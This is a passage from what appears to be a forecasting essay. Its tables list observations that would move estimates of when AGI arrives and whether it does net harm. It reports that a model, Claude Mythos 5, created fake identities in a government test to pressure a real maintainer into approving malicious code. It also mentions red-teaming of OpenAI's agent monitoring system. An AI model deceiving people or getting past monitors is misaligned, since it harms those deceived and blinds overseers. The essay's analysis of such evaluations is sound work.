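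Benjamin Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's can disagree because Anthropic's includes more coding and other long tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's, since coding matters more to a feedback loop. That makes sense for a forecast of SAR, but neither index covers enough ordinary work for a forecast of AI that can do every desk job. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also stresses that most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

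METR's findings are good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, fair evidence that AI caused much of the speedup, and much weaker evidence about how long it will last. Forecasters who expected AI to be of little use in research for years should revise their estimates a lot, but those who already expected a feedback loop, and doubted only that it would continue, have little reason to.

### What would move the date of AGI

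Each row of the table gives an observation, the assumption it would test and roughly how large it would have to be to move the estimates. The thresholds are judgements, and several are extrapolated from current trends.

| What to watch | Premise it tests | AGI sooner | AGI later |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon in June 2027 | Models keep mastering longer tasks at the recent pace | Above 190 hours | Below 55 hours |
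| 80% time horizon on AI companies' own research tasks at the end of 2027 | Models become reliable as well as capable | Above 2 hours | Below 30 minutes |
| AI evaluations that models design for METR, by the end of 2027 | Judgement improves along with coding | METR's staff adopt several | They still find none useful |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic in late 2027 | AI's help with research compounds | More than 3 times the old rate | Less than 1.5 times |
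| A company that speeds up research without giving it more computers | Software can improve on a fixed stock of hardware | The faster pace lasts a year | The pace falls back within months |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | Companies can keep adding computing power | 92 gigawatts by 2028 | Below 60 gigawatts in 2030 |
| A model that spends a month in one job | Models can learn what nobody wrote down for them | It clearly beats a new copy that has its notes | No difference by the end of 2028 |
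| Robots in homes they haven't seen before | Physical work won't hold AI back (for HLMI and FAOL only) | They do most chores at human speed by 2029 | They still need a person's help in 2032 |
| A pause by all the leading companies | Nobody deliberately slows down | – | Later by about the length of the pause |

A result between the two thresholds should change most people's estimates only a little. For example, if time horizons keep growing at the pace that Kinniment and colleagues found, the longest will be about 104 hours in June 2027. Forecasters will learn almost nothing from headlines about AI finishing two and a half weeks of work, because they had already assumed that growth. A horizon of about 54 hours then would mean the doubling time had gone back to seven months.

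Some observations should change one group's estimates and not another's. If METR measures an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2027, the median LEAP expert's date for it will have been three years too late, and the panel should ask whether its date for AGI depends on the same assumption. The AI Futures Project would have no reason to change its forecast. In the data-centre row, the median LEAP expert expects 92 gigawatts in 2030, so reaching that figure on time should not change the panel's dates. A shortfall would matter most to people who expect computing power to sustain progress if the software loop stalls.

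The thresholds for reliability come from OpenAI's figures, which put the 80% horizon for real research tasks at only about 16 minutes in October. To reach two hours by the end of 2027, that horizon would have to double about every five months, as the 50% horizon did. If it stays near 16 minutes while models keep setting records, a person will still have to check most of their work, and forecasts that extrapolate from the records will look too early.

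The cost of using AI could also slow progress, even if the technology kept improving. According to dprkay, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were each using at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. That is nearly $1.9 million per researcher over a working year. The figure probably uses list prices, but even if the true cost is a tenth of that, the company can afford only a few more doublings. If research kept accelerating after spending per researcher stopped growing, that would suggest that the models were improving rather than only being used more.

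A predicted date that passes without SAR is also evidence. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a fast view, on which SAR has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance to a slow view, on which it has a 10% chance of arriving by then. If 2028 ends without SAR, the probability they give the fast view should fall to 25%. But this works only if nobody has paused AI development in the meantime.

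### What would move the date of net harm

The table below lists observations that bear on how much harm and how much good AI does at a given level of ability, with the date of AGI held fixed.

| What to watch | Premise it tests | Net harm sooner or likelier | Net harm later or less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of incidents | The damage stays small compared with the benefits | One event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion before 2029 | No such event by 2031, although far more people rely on AI |
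| Alignment tests | Models behave in use as they do in tests | Companies keep finding serious misbehaviour that their tests missed | Outsiders hide faults in models, and the tests find nine in ten |
| Defences | People can repair weaknesses before criminals use them | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI pass $70 billion before 2031 | Losses stay below $46 billion in 2031 despite rapid AI progress |
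| Agreements to slow down | Developers can stop when they see danger | A company breaks an agreed limit and nothing happens | American and Chinese developers accept limits that outsiders can check |
| Benefits reaching people | The gains go beyond those who own or build AI | Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria still kill 2.3 million a year in 2030 | They kill fewer than 2 million |

A single disaster would be stronger evidence than a year without one. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply a yearly chance of about 3.5% for an event of the size in the table. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that the true risk is four times as high, or 14% a year, and a 60% chance that the experts' figure is right. If such an event happens in the next 12 months, they should raise the 40% to 73%. If it doesn't, they should lower it only to 37%. Several years without a disaster would eventually be reassuring,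 but not if AI became much more capable in the meantime, because the yearly risk would have changed.

How an incident happens can matter more than how much harm it does. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has disclosed that in a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The British testers have found no evidence of harm outside the test. Even so, a model that deceives a stranger to finish its task is a worse sign than one that breaks something through carelessness, because deception can hide the problems people need to notice and correct.

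Tests and monitoring are useful only if they catch such behaviour. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, though METR hasn't verified this. If outsiders repeated the exercise every few months and found fewer weaknesses each time, that would be better evidence of safety than a model's good behaviour, since bad behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

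It would also help to know how much of the new research labour goes into safety. If AI does the work of ten researchers for each one Anthropic employs, it could speed up research on alignment as well as capabilities, and the chance that AGI does net harm might fall even as AGI comes closer. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. A company could publish the share going to safety without revealing how it trains its models, and a rise in that share over time would be one of the more encouraging observations available.

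An agreement to slow down normally delays AGI as well. It would not change the date if it took effect only at a certain level of capability, for instance by requiring companies to stop and test any model that can do AI research unaided. Developers would reach that level when they otherwise would have, but would be less likely to hand their research over to a system nobody understood. The estimate depends on whether outsiders can check compliance, since each company has a reason to suspect the others of continuing in secret.

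Benefits are slower to show up than incidents, and AI is only one influence on them. The table's disease thresholds lie on straight lines drawn from the 2.5 million deaths in 2023 to the LEAP experts' forecasts for 2050. A new malaria vaccine or a cut in foreign aid could push deaths past either threshold even if AI had no effect. To attribute a change to AI, researchers would have to compare places that adopted a particular drug or diagnostic tool early with similar places that adopted it late. These comparisons would be worth setting up now, while some places still lack the tools.
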